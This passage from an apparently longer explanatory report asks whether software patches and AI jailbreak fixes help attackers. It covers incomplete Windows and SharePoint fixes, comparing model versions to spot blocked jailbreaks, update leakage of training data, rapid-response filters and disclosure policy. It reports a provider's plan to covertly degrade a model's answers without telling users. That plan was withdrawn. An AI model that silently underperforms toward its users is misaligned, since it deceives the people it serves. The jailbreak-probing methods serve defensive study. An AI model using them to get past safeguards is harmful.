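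But AI also gives vendors more to fix, which makes shorter deadlines harder to meet. If a deadline expires before the patch is ready, publishing the flaw exposes every customer, including those who would have installed the fix immediately. If the vendor meets the deadline by testing less, the patch may break something.

The additional 30 days protect customers less when a model can work out the flaw from the patch within hours. Publishing sooner would help defenders detect attacks, but it would also help attackers who can't analyze the patch themselves. Judging by Microsoft's August sample, many companies still haven't finished updating after 30 days.

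## Can a fix help attack systems that have installed it?

A patch can also lead attackers to a related flaw that it doesn't fix. They can use that flaw even against customers who installed the patch on the first day, and those customers then have to wait for another fix.

Suppose a picture viewer has a routine that copies a picture into a block of memory without checking that it fits. The viewer uses the routine both to open a picture and to draw a small preview of it.

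| Case | What the vendor repairs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fix | Adds a size check when a user opens a picture | The preview still calls the unchecked routine |
| Repeated mistake | Adds the check to the routine itself | A separate routine copies captions without a check |
| Copied code | Adds the check to the routine itself | Another company's viewer contains a copy of the old routine |

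In each case, anyone who reads the patch learns that the program did not check the size of its input, and can look for other places where the check is still missing.

### A check that came too late

In December 2025 the hacking group APT28, also known as Fancy Bear, attacked targets in Ukraine and several EU countries. *A Shortcut to Coercion* (Dahan, 2026) describes the malicious shortcut file the group used, which made Windows load a program from the attackers' server. Windows ran the program without first passing it to SmartScreen, its filter for untrusted software. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-21510, in February 2026 by adding the missing check just before the program runs.

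Dahan, who works for Akamai, compared the two versions and then tested the new one. SmartScreen now blocked the program, but the patched machine still contacted the attackers' server at an earlier step, even if the user never clicked the shortcut. Windows also tried to log in to that server, which gave the attackers a value computed from the user's password. They could use it to try to recover the password or to impersonate the user elsewhere. Akamai had left the details of CVE-2026-21510 out of a February article because the fix was incomplete.

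Microsoft fixed the remaining flaw, CVE-2026-32202, in April. Help Net Security's *CISA, Microsoft warn of active exploitation of Windows Shell vulnerability (CVE-2026-32202)* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting it too. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-32202* (2026), CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited flaws on 28 April and set a 12 May deadline for dealing with it.

These attackers may have learned nothing from the February patch. A shortcut made for the first flaw would apparently still have made a patched machine contact the attacker's server, so anyone who already had such a shortcut could have noticed the logins arriving. In October, Satnam Narang of Tenable said nobody had yet attributed the attacks on the second flaw. Help Net Security's *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)* (2026) quotes him on a third exploited flaw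 in the same part of Windows, which may or may not stem from another incomplete fix.

The April fix may also have had gaps. 0patch's *Broken official patches for Windows Shell Spoofing Vulnerability (CVE-2026-32202)* (2026) reported in June that the fix failed on several older versions of Windows that Microsoft still supported. 0patch benefits from this finding because it sells its own patches for such versions, but it says it notified Microsoft.

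### Two narrow repairs in SharePoint

At a hacking contest in May 2025, a team from Viettel Cyber Security combined two SharePoint flaws to take over a server. One let the team skip the login, and the other let it run code. Microsoft patched both on 8 July. Kaspersky's *ToolShell* explains that each patch covered little.

The login flaw arose because SharePoint relaxed its checks for requests that claimed to come from the sign-out page. The July patch removed this exception only for the page that the exploit requested. Kaspersky got past the new check by adding one character to that page's address, much as a backslash had got past the ASP.NET filter in 2006. On 20 July Microsoft replaced the check with a list of pages that may use the exception, so SharePoint now refuses addresses with unexpected spellings.

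The other flaw was in how SharePoint turns stored data back into working objects. SharePoint checks which types of object the data contains, but an attacker could get a dangerous type past the check by placing it inside a list. The first patch left the check unchanged and only marked as unsafe one component through which an attacker could reach the flaw. Even that took effect only if an administrator ran a separate configuration tool, a step Microsoft's guidance did not mention. The second patch repaired the check, which also closed the routes through other components. Kaspersky found the exploit almost identical to one for a flaw from 2020, CVE-2020-1147, so the underlying mistake had probably survived an earlier repair.

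It is less clear whether attackers used these bypasses in the first wave. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), first published on 19 July, names the second pair of flaws, and many people assumed the attacks had relied on them. But heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint* reports that the attacks of 17 July used the original pair. The attack that Kaspersky studied also needed the extra character to work on an updated server. According to Rapid7 (2025), Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the login bypass, though CISA listed the other new flaw as exploited.

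The distinction affects statistics on attack speed, because the attacks began nine days after a patch if they used the original flaws, but about three days before one if they used the bypasses. Only the bypasses fit Mandiant's account, in which at least two groups attacked before a patch existed.

### The same mistake, or the same code

Windows has a helper program that lets 32-bit applications print. Applications send it numbered messages, and one type of message let the sender choose what data the helper copied and where to. An attacker who controlled Internet Explorer could use this to take over the helper, which has more privileges. After Microsoft fixed that flaw, CVE-2019-0880, attackers exploited the same mistake in the code for another message type. Maddie Stone, then a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021)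 that the two flaws differed only in the message number and the position of the data within the message.

Microsoft's fix for the second flaw was incomplete too. It replaced the memory addresses in the messages with distances from a starting point, so an attacker only had to rewrite the same request using distances. Stone reported this in September 2020. A patch in January 2021 made the helper check that it copied data only within the message's own memory.

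A patch can expose another company's customers when both companies' products contain code copied from the same source. In November 2014 Microsoft received a report that its code for reading fonts mishandled negative numbers in one font instruction, which let a malicious font read and write memory that it shouldn't. Microsoft and Apple had each started their own version of this code from Adobe's more than 20 years earlier. In 2020 attackers exploited nearly the same mistake in another instruction in Apple's version. Stone had little doubt that studying Microsoft's fix would have helped an attacker find Apple's flaw. She was less sure that anyone could have expected Apple to follow fixes to a competitor's code.

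Many products also include the same library, so one flaw can affect them all. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024), in *We’re All in this Together*, concluded that two exploited flaws from 2023, one listed under Chrome and the other under Apple's image software, were the same bug, which also affected Android and Firefox. When one of these products gets a fix, an attacker can use it to study the others until they get theirs.

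Phone owners may be vulnerable in this way even if they have installed every available update. ARM fixed a flaw in its graphics driver in October 2022, and Google found attackers exploiting it in November. Android did not include the fix in its security bulletin until April 2023.

### How many exploited flaws are variants

Project Zero counted an exploited zero-day as a variant if it was closely related to a flaw that was already public. The count includes repeated mistakes, similar flaws in copied code and flaws left open by incomplete fixes. It also includes regressions, in which a vendor fixes a flaw properly and later brings it back by accident.

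The 2020 figures come from Stone's review of that year, the figures for the first half of 2022 from Stone (2022), and the figures for all of 2022 from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

| Period | Exploited zero-days | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

These counts are dated, but they appear to be the newest. In their review of 2025, Charrier and colleagues do not report how many zero-days were variants. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) judged only 2 of 58 exploited zero-days to be novel. That is a looser measure than a count of variants, because a flaw can follow a familiar pattern without being closely related to any particular earlier flaw.

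Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 were related to zero-days that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021. In those cases the vendor knew that attackers were interested in that part of the program, and usually had an exploit or a description of one to study.

The rise from 25% to 41% could be chance, given so few flaws. Stone also doubted that attackers had really exploited one of the six variants from 2020, a Firefox flaw, because nobody had found a way to trigger it without shutting the program down. Google offers four explanations for the rise:

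- defenders got better at recognising variants;
- they got better at detecting attacks that use variants;
- attackers used more of them;
- vendors' fixes became less thorough.

It suspects a combination of all four.

The total for 2022 also changed later, from 41 exploited zero-days to 62, when Google merged its records with Mandiant's. If the longer list contains all of the original 41, the share of variants could be between 27% (if none of the 21 additional flaws was a variant) and 61% (if all of them were). The counts are good evidence that variants were common among the attacks that defenders detected, but they don't establish a precise share or a trend.

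### How defenders look for variants

Variant analysis is the search for flaws similar to one already reported. It starts with root-cause analysis, which identifies the mistake that made the attack possible, not only the input that triggered it. Analysts then look for the same pattern elsewhere in the program, read the rest of the affected component closely, and ask why their own fuzzers missed the flaw. They also compare the proposed patch with the root cause to see whether any route of attack remains.

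Stone calls a patch complete if it is both correct, meaning it stops all exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive, meaning it applies the repair everywhere that needs it. She urges vendors to show their planned fix to the researcher who reported the flaw, who may spot a gap before release. Otherwise the researcher has to compare the old and new files afterwards, as an attacker would.

Some gaps in fixes are easy to find. In September 2019 Microsoft patched a flaw in JScript, an old version of JavaScript in Internet Explorer. The proof of concept (PoC) for that flaw still worked after the patch, so Microsoft had to issue a second one in November. Running the PoC once on the patched version would have exposed the problem.

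Repeating such a test on every later version catches regressions, because the test fails if the old trigger works again. Stone (2022) describes a regression in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Developers had fixed the flaw completely in 2013, but a change in 2016 brought it back, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022. However, publishing the test alongside a fix also gives attackers the trigger.

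Even when a search finds a variant, some users may remain unprotected. Researchers Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi studied a flaw in Apple's operating systems that attackers had exploited in 2020, and found a close variant that December. After seeing that Apple had fixed the variant in test versions of newer systems, they presented it at a conference in April 2021. Attackers exploited the variant on an older version of macOS, using the same technique as in the talk.

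### Root causes and symptoms

A fix for a symptom blocks the reported attack but leaves the underlying mistake in place. A fix for the root cause removes that mistake, and the two fixes can differ only in where a line of code is placed, as happened in FreeType, a library that draws fonts.

In 2014 Project Zero reported that a very large picture inside a font could make FreeType reserve too little memory. The developers added a check that rejected pictures more than 32,767 pixels wide or high, but it ran after FreeType had shortened each dimension from 32 bits to 16. A width of 65,537 became 1, because 16 bits can hold only the remainder after dividing by 65,536. The picture passed the check, and FreeType reserved memory for a picture one pixel wide but used the original width when copying it in. Attackers exploited this flaw through Chrome in 2020. The new fix applies the same limit before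 FreeType shortens the numbers, and Stone says a check there in 2014 would have prevented both flaws.

A fix for the root cause doesn't hide a flaw any better, and may even make it easier to understand. But what an attacker learns from it becomes less useful as customers install the patch. In Microsoft's August 2026 sample, about a quarter of devices were still unpatched after four weeks, so if the fix is complete, an exploit ready by then would work only on those. An attacker who has found a bypass can use it on all the devices, about four times as many, until a second patch reaches them. An AI company that blocks one wording of a jailbreak but not similar wordings may face the same problem.

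Complete fixes take longer, and customers under attack may need something sooner. A broader fix can also cause new problems. After researchers found a way around a fix in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Google released a more cautious one in 2020, which introduced another security flaw. A vendor can reasonably ship a narrow fix first if it keeps working on the root cause, though some attackers will look for the weaknesses it leaves in the meantime.

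### Did the attacker learn it from the patch?

Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, argues that attackers take the path of least resistance, which makes a half-repaired flaw an obvious target. But an attacker who exploits a later, related flaw may not have read the earlier fix, because there are other ways to find such a flaw.

An attack that follows a patch may not have been derived from it. Between 2018 and 2020, attackers exploited four closely related JScript flaws, each after Microsoft had patched the one before, and Google attributed all four to the same group. The group may have read each patch to find what Microsoft had missed, but it could also have found several flaws at once and kept some for later use. Stone (2020) notes that Ivan Fratric of Project Zero had discovered several flaws of this kind in January 2018, 11 months before Google detected the first of these attacks, and says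 that most researchers find more than one flaw at a time.

Different people also find the same flaw independently. Google saw growing signs of this in 2022 and suggested that published research was one reason, because many people read the same article and get similar ideas.

Outsiders rarely have records of how an attacker found a flaw. SiCk described reading a public fix for part of Dirty Frag, which is related to Copy Fail, but exploited the flaw that the fix repaired rather than a variant. In four of Wijayadi and colleagues' tests, an AI agent went from the patched flaw to a different one, but the researchers never tried those exploits on an updated machine.

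## What can an attacker learn from a fixed jailbreak or a changed refusal?

Attackers study software patches mainly because some machines don't have them yet. That reason mostly doesn't apply when a company blocks a jailbreak on a hosted model, because the company changes the model on its own servers and every user gets the new version at about the same time. The original jailbreak then stops working there, so knowing what changed can help an attacker only indirectly, by pointing to related jailbreaks that still work or suggesting what to try on other companies' models and older versions.

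The change is also harder to read than a software patch, because outsiders usually have less to compare.

| | Software patch | Fix to a hosted model | Fix to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can compare | Old and new code | Old and new responses | Old and new parameters, and the responses |
| Where the old version survives | On machines without the patch | Nowhere, unless the provider keeps it available | On any computer with a copy |
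| How much changes | Often a few functions | Outsiders can't tell directly | Possibly every parameter |
| How outsiders check that the fix is complete | Read the new code and test it | Try more inputs | Try more inputs or study the parameters |

### One update for everyone

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a jailbreak fix in unusual detail. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a technique for bypassing its safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and restored access on 1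 July. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

The suspension shows how quickly a provider can change what everyone uses. Willison (2026), a software developer, still had access at 9:01 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and his script recorded the cutoff at 9:59 pm. Businesses, by contrast, often take weeks to install a Windows patch.

An attacker with a Windows exploit needs a victim who hasn't updated, but an attacker with a jailbreak usually needs only the model, because the people they go on to harm don't have to be using it. They can therefore choose the weakest available version, however quickly everyone else moves to the new one.

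This matters most for open-weight models. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. An attacker who knew of no jailbreak could, in principle, compare the two versions, work out what the developer had blocked, and use it on the old copy indefinitely. However, anyone with the model's weights can also weaken or remove its safeguards, so the attacker may not need a jailbreak.

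### Five changes among twenty-five

Language models don't always respond to the same input in the same way, so a comparison has to use probabilities. Let r(x) be the chance that the old version refuses input x, and r′(x) the chance that the new version refuses it. The behavioural difference between the versions is the set of inputs on which they respond differently:

D = {x : r(x) ≠ r′(x)}.

In practice, an observer would count only differences above some minimum size. A fixed jailbreak is an input for which r(x) is low and r′(x) is high.

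The 2008 method of Brumley and colleagues found much the same kind of input, but it started from a check that the patch had added, and a refusal gives an attacker no such check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that data shapes machine-learning models more than a programmer's logic does, so their flaws are often harder to pinpoint, though they can be easy to exploit.

Suppose an attacker sends the same 1,000 prompts to a model before and after an update. The fix turns 5 answers into refusals, and another 20 prompts get a different result by chance. The attacker sees 25 changes, only 5 of which come from the fix.

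Twenty chance changes may be a low estimate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which responses from the same version were inconsistent 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At those rates, 28 or 70 of the 1,000 prompts would change without any update.

The attacker can remove some of this noise by ignoring prompts that went from refused to answered, which are probably irrelevant because a fix should turn answers into refusals. If the changes due to chance split evenly between the two directions, 15 prompts remain, of which 5 are real leads.

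Repeating the test helps more. Suppose the changes due to chance all come from borderline prompts that both versions refuse half the time. If the attacker sends one of these prompts five more times to each version, the chance of getting five answers from the old version and five refusals from the new one is 1 in 1,024. Repeating all 25 prompts this way would take 250 requests and would probably leave only the five that the fix changed.

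That works only while the old version is available. Afterwards, the attacker has one saved response to each prompt from the old version and can rerun prompts only on the new one. Rerunning a prompt that the new version refuses half of the time would still show that the difference between versions may be due to chance, but it would not show this for a prompt that both versions refuse 98% of the time and that the old version happened to answer once.

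A bigger problem is that the comparison covers only the prompts on the list. If a fix affects one prompt in a million, 1,000 prompts chosen at random have about a 0.1% chance of including an affected one. The list in the example would contain five affected prompts only if the attacker had already suspected that prompts like them would work, most likely because the five were old jailbreaks. The attacker would then learn that the company had blocked a technique they already knew about, whereas someone who compares two versions of a program can discover a flaw they had never heard of.

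A changed refusal may not indicate a fix. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August to reduce "fallbacks", in which a less capable model takes over after a question about biology. Fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version can find software vulnerabilities but still can't be used to develop exploits for them. In both cases the company had decided to allow more and announced it. An attacker who noticed the changed responses but hadn't read the announcements might have spent time looking for a flaw that wasn't there.

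### Better ways to compare versions

Researchers have built tools for comparing models, mostly so that developers and auditors can find unwanted changes. These tools work best on changes that affect many responses.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented differences. The share of responses containing a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share containing typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The increase in tables is about 132 responses per 1,000 prompts, compared with the five refusals in the invented example.

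*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find differences without deciding beforehand what to look for. A language model reads pairs of responses, typically 20, and proposes a difference in plain words. The researchers then test that proposal statistically on other prompts, which guards against patterns that appeared by chance. But if a fix affects only 5 prompts in 1,000, a random set of 20 pairs has about a 10% chance of including one of them. The method would do better on prompts from the subject area the fix affects, so the attacker would again need some idea of what that area is.

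Kaplan measured how small a change such a comparison can reliably detect. He first compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then trained models on varying amounts of harmful advice to produce changes of known strength. With a modest number of questions, the method could detect shifts of a few percentage points, but a fix that changes 0.5% of responses would probably be too small to detect. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the model grading its answers, so asking more questions improved the measurement more than using a better grader did.

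The result also depends on the model's settings. One of Kaplan's two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, a version trained on data that was three-quarters harmful behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. Readings of its internal state also moved steadily, so someone with the parameters could have detected a change that didn't appear in its normal answers. Kaplan studied harmful training, not jailbreak fixes, but a comparison of two safeguards under a single setting could miss a difference in the same way.

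Updates can also bring back weaknesses that were fixed earlier. In a small pilot, *Alteron* (2026) tested a text classifier through three ordinary updates, including retraining it and making it smaller. The results suggest that an update can make a classifier more accurate or efficient but still worsen some of its behaviour. Many safeguards are themselves classifiers, so an attacker with a collection of blocked jailbreaks might do better to retry them after each update than to work out what the update was for. Providers can run the same test before they release an update.

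### Refusals that users can't see

An attacker can learn from an open refusal that a safeguard detected the request. When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user, and another model answers instead. The notice helps users whose requests were harmless, but it also lets an attacker see whether each attempt was blocked.

Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that its safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing models would not be visible to the user. The system would make Fable 5 less effective at the task instead of refusing or switching models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

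Outsiders, including honest customers, would struggle to tell such a rare and partial change from ordinary variation in answer quality. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company reversed course after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Vendors that ship silent patches face a similar objection, but their customers still get a working program, whereas Anthropic's customers would have received worse answers without knowing why.

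### What two versions reveal about training data

The strongest evidence that a model update can leak information comes from research on training data. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) compared language models before and after retraining to try to recover text that was in only one version's training data.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Let M be the old model and M′ the new one. The differential score of a sequence of n tokens adds up the changes in their probabilities:

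DS = Σ [M′(tᵢ | earlier tokens) − M(tᵢ | earlier tokens)], for i = 1 to n.

Suppose the old model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05, and the new one gives them 0.01, 0.32, 0.60 and 0.75. The differences are 0, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, which add up to a score of 1.5. A common phrase may have a higher probability in both models, but it scores close to zero because the update hardly changed its probabilities. The attack builds sequences one token at a time and keeps those with the highest scores.

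In one test, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 25,000 tokens from 940 newsgroup messages added. Given the word "Turkey", their method, which compares the old and new models, returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. That phrase appeared six times in the added messages and never in the Reddit comments. An equivalent search using only the new model did not return it in the top 10,000 results.

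The same comparison works in reverse when a company deletes data. If it retrains a model without someone's messages, anyone with both versions can look for sequences that have become less probable, so deleting the messages may expose them. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that the company may be unable to erase every copy of the old model, since some users update slowly and others may have copied it.

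Two other studies found similar leaks. In *Updates-Leak* (2019), Salem and colleagues sent the same inputs to two versions of a model and used the differences in the outputs to infer what data the owner had added. When the owner had added one item, they tried to infer its label or reconstruct it. For several items, they estimated the mix of labels or tried to reconstruct the set.

In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), Chen and colleagues studied unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model. They compared the model's outputs before and after unlearning to judge whether a particular record had been deleted. Across five datasets, this often worked better than the usual attack on a single model, especially when the model generalised well. It could also work when the owner had deleted a group of records together.

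*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) extended the idea to newer language models. It tested exact unlearning, in which the new model has the properties of one trained without the deleted data. On one measure of how much deleted text an attacker could recover, the new version alone scored 0.006, the old version alone 0.114, and the two together 0.249. Comparing the versions roughly doubled the old version's score, but that score was already about 19 times the new version's. Access to the old model probably matters more for jailbreaks too, because someone who can still use it and knows a jailbreak that works on it doesn't need to learn anything from the new one.

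Attempts to hide these leaks have had mixed results. In the study by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, adding harmless data to an update did not reliably protect the private text, much as unrelated changes in a software update often fail to hide a fix. Returning only some of the model's predictions was more promising, but the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a later attack that can detect a deleted record from the model's chosen label alone.

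All of this research concerns training data, and none of the studies tried to recover a jailbreak from the update that blocked it. A similar leak is conceivable, because a company that trains a classifier on recent jailbreaks has training examples it wants to keep secret. But a user normally sees only whether the classifier blocked a request, which is far less information than the probability of every possible next word.

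### How far a fix reaches

As with software variants, a company that fixes a jailbreak has to block more than the one example it received.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a company could do this. They used six known jailbreak strategies against three models, each with a separate filter that checked requests before they reached the model. They assumed that the company had seen one successful example of each strategy. For each example, they had a language model write about 1,000 imitations covering different harmful requests, then trained the filter on them.

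The success rate fell by an average of 99.6% for the original strategies and by 93.6% for variants that the filter had not seen. Suppose both had worked half of the time before the fix. Afterwards, the original strategy would work about 2 times in 1,000 and the variant about 32 times in 1,000. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need about 500 with the original but only about 31 with the variant. The fix would still have made the variant much less useful, and a provider might notice 31 suspicious requests from one account.

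Much of the filter's success came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues trained it on the observed examples alone, the average attack success rate across originals and variants was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the largest number of imitations. A simpler defence that searched for patterns in the text performed well against the original strategies but lost much more of its advantage against variants, so it more closely resembles a software patch that treats the symptom.

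These results provide little evidence about an attacker who studies the fix, because Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves to imitate how attackers might adapt. They warn that people who learn how a response system works may be able to design attacks around it, and say this needs more research. The models they tested are also now old.

Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for its Fable 5 fix has a similar limitation, because it applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report and Anthropic gives no separate figure for variants. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the percentage reductions in success rate looked fairly close for originals and variants, but the variants' remaining success rate was 16 times that of the originals.

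After the Fable 5 fix, the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The best filter in Peng and colleagues' 2024 study caused only a small increase in refusals. The difference may come from the subject. They measured refusals on general chat requests, whereas in security work, finding a vulnerability to repair it can look almost the same as finding one to attack it. Blocking a wider range of inputs leaves fewer jailbreak variants that work but gives more customers a reason to complain.

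Other results from 2026 concern whole safeguards rather than the repair of one jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defence by January without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, though they found narrower ones. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The tests involved different models and attack methods, so the times don't directly rank the defences. They suggest that a safeguard can withstand one group of attackers for a long time and still fail quickly against another group or method.

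Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They also report research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Combinations make complete fixes difficult. Twenty techniques can form 190 pairs, and a company that tests its fix only against each technique separately leaves all of those pairs untested.

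*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many known jailbreaks still worked on three successive Anthropic models. The counts come from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and catalogues them. Of the catalogued jailbreaks, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and only 11 on Fable 5, but the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short.

The fall suggests that Anthropic's defences against known techniques improved, although 0DIN sells security testing and Hall does not give the size of the catalogue. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum. The comparison also favours newer models, because researchers could have developed many of the catalogued jailbreaks on older ones. It measures how well old attacks work on a new model, and an attacker who adapted them to Fable 5 might have more success.

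### Other companies' models and older versions

A fix by one company doesn't protect the others' AI systems. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes how researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by rewording requests in a single style. It adds that the leading companies all build their safeguards with the same basic techniques. An attacker who sees one company block a type of request therefore has some reason to try it elsewhere, much as Microsoft's font fix could have led an attacker to the same mistake in Apple's code.

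The other companies may not hear about the problem first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and similar weapons forbids participants to disclose even resolved ones without permission. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all findings. It is unclear whether these rules let a researcher warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards explicitly allows this. Confidentiality keeps the details from attackers, so someone who notices a changed refusal has no advisory to help explain it. But an attacker who already has the jailbreak can try it on every model the same day.

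Older versions of a model can also remain available through its provider. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead, so the older model has to stay in service. In 0DIN's tests, Opus 4.8 was vulnerable to 91 catalogued jailbreaks. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working on Fable 5 could try it on Opus 4.8 without understanding the fix.

How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak that works only on an older model depends on what that model can do. An unpatched computer may hold the same valuable data as a patched one, but an older AI model is generally less capable, so the jailbreak may be of little use for the most difficult tasks. Fixing the newest model may make little difference for easier tasks that older models can also do. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including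 several of its own older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. That supports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor, though the company had an interest in that conclusion. CNAS described the severity as contested while the model was still suspended.

### Has a fix ever led attackers to a bypass?

There appears to be no published case of an attacker studying a jailbreak fix and using what they learned to find a bypass. Such cases could easily go unrecorded, because attackers rarely explain how they found a jailbreak, providers don't publish the requests they receive, and confidentiality agreements cover many of the findings that researchers report. For software, by contrast, SiCk has described building a Linux exploit from a public fix.

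The nearest evidence is about new defences, not fixes to individual jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues note that people have publicly broken some of the best defences for language models within hours of release. Those attackers had a new defence to examine, but their speed doesn't show that they learned anything from it. In computer vision, where researchers have studied similar attacks for longer, existing attacks have often defeated new defences after some tuning.

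Some jailbreakers seem to see a fix mainly as a loss. The Indian Express reports that people who discover a jailbreak sometimes keep it private so that companies won't fix it. They would have less reason to do that if a fix usually led them to another jailbreak that worked as well.

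## Do published jailbreak papers help attackers more than defenders?

Academic researchers usually publish the jailbreaks they discover, and an attacker can learn much more from a paper than from a change in what a model refuses. A paper typically explains why the attack works, which models it worked on and how often it succeeded, and some include code. Companies and other researchers can use the same details to build better defences.

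Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication favours defenders when they can use the knowledge to fix the vulnerability quickly and completely. This is often true of software flaws, because a patch usually takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw and is easy to distribute. They conclude, more tentatively, that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science.

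### Who gains from publication

How much a paper helps attackers depends on whether they would have learned its contents anyway and whether they can apply them. Shevlane and Dafoe say the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it.

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Fifty could work out a certain attack themselves, 300 could carry it out from a written description, and 700 could run finished code. A paper without code adds 250 capable attackers, and releasing the code adds another 400. If one of the fifty would have posted the attack on a forum anyway, the paper adds far fewer.

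Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers sometimes argue that a paper does no harm because another group would soon have published the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this because every group could make the same excuse.

How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will work on it, whether a good solution exists and how hard that solution is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before today's chatbots existed and were mainly concerned with AI that deceives people. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices, which no company can patch.

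A provider can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, while many organisations take weeks to install a software patch. But the model's fix may block only some versions of a jailbreak.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a complete fix matters. Suppose attackers successfully use a jailbreak once a day, publication would raise that to ten times a day, and the provider needs 14 days to deploy a fix after learning of the jailbreak. The table gives the number of successful uses in a year.

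| What the researcher does | Fix lets 1% through | Fix lets 10% through | Fix lets 50% through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody, so there is no fix | 365 | 365 | 365 |
| Tells the provider and never publishes | 18 | 49 | 190 |
| Tells the provider and publishes once the fix is in place | 49 | 365 | 1,769 |
| Publishes immediately | 175 | 491 | 1,895 |

If publication increases use tenfold, publishing does better than silence only if the fix stops more than nine in ten attempts. A private report does best in every column of the table. The case for publishing therefore depends on factors the table doesn't include, such as other companies with the same weakness, researchers who could design a better defence, and providers that ignore private reports.

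### Prompts, methods and defences

Jailbreak papers contain different kinds of knowledge, and Shevlane and Dafoe's factors apply to them differently.

| | A single working prompt | A general attack method | The design of a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Often | Fewer could | Partly, by testing the defence |
| Skill needed to use it | Almost none | Some, but less with code | A lot, because the attacker still has to find a way past it |
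| Can a provider respond fully? | Usually, for that prompt | Often only in part | It can change the defence |
| Who else can use it for defence? | Few people | Other providers and researchers | Any company building safeguards |

Publishing a single jailbreak prompt before the provider has blocked it helps attackers and gives defenders little that a private report would not. Publishing a general method is harder to judge, because more defenders need to know about it, but attackers can keep adapting it after providers block the paper's examples.

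A paper about a defence can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how a University of Washington team built Grover, a model to generate fake news, and a detector for its articles. When the team removed every article the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them too. An attacker with a copy of a jailbreak filter could similarly test prompts in private and send only those that pass. A provider can reduce this risk by publishing how its filter works without releasing the trained filter.

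### From paper to working attack

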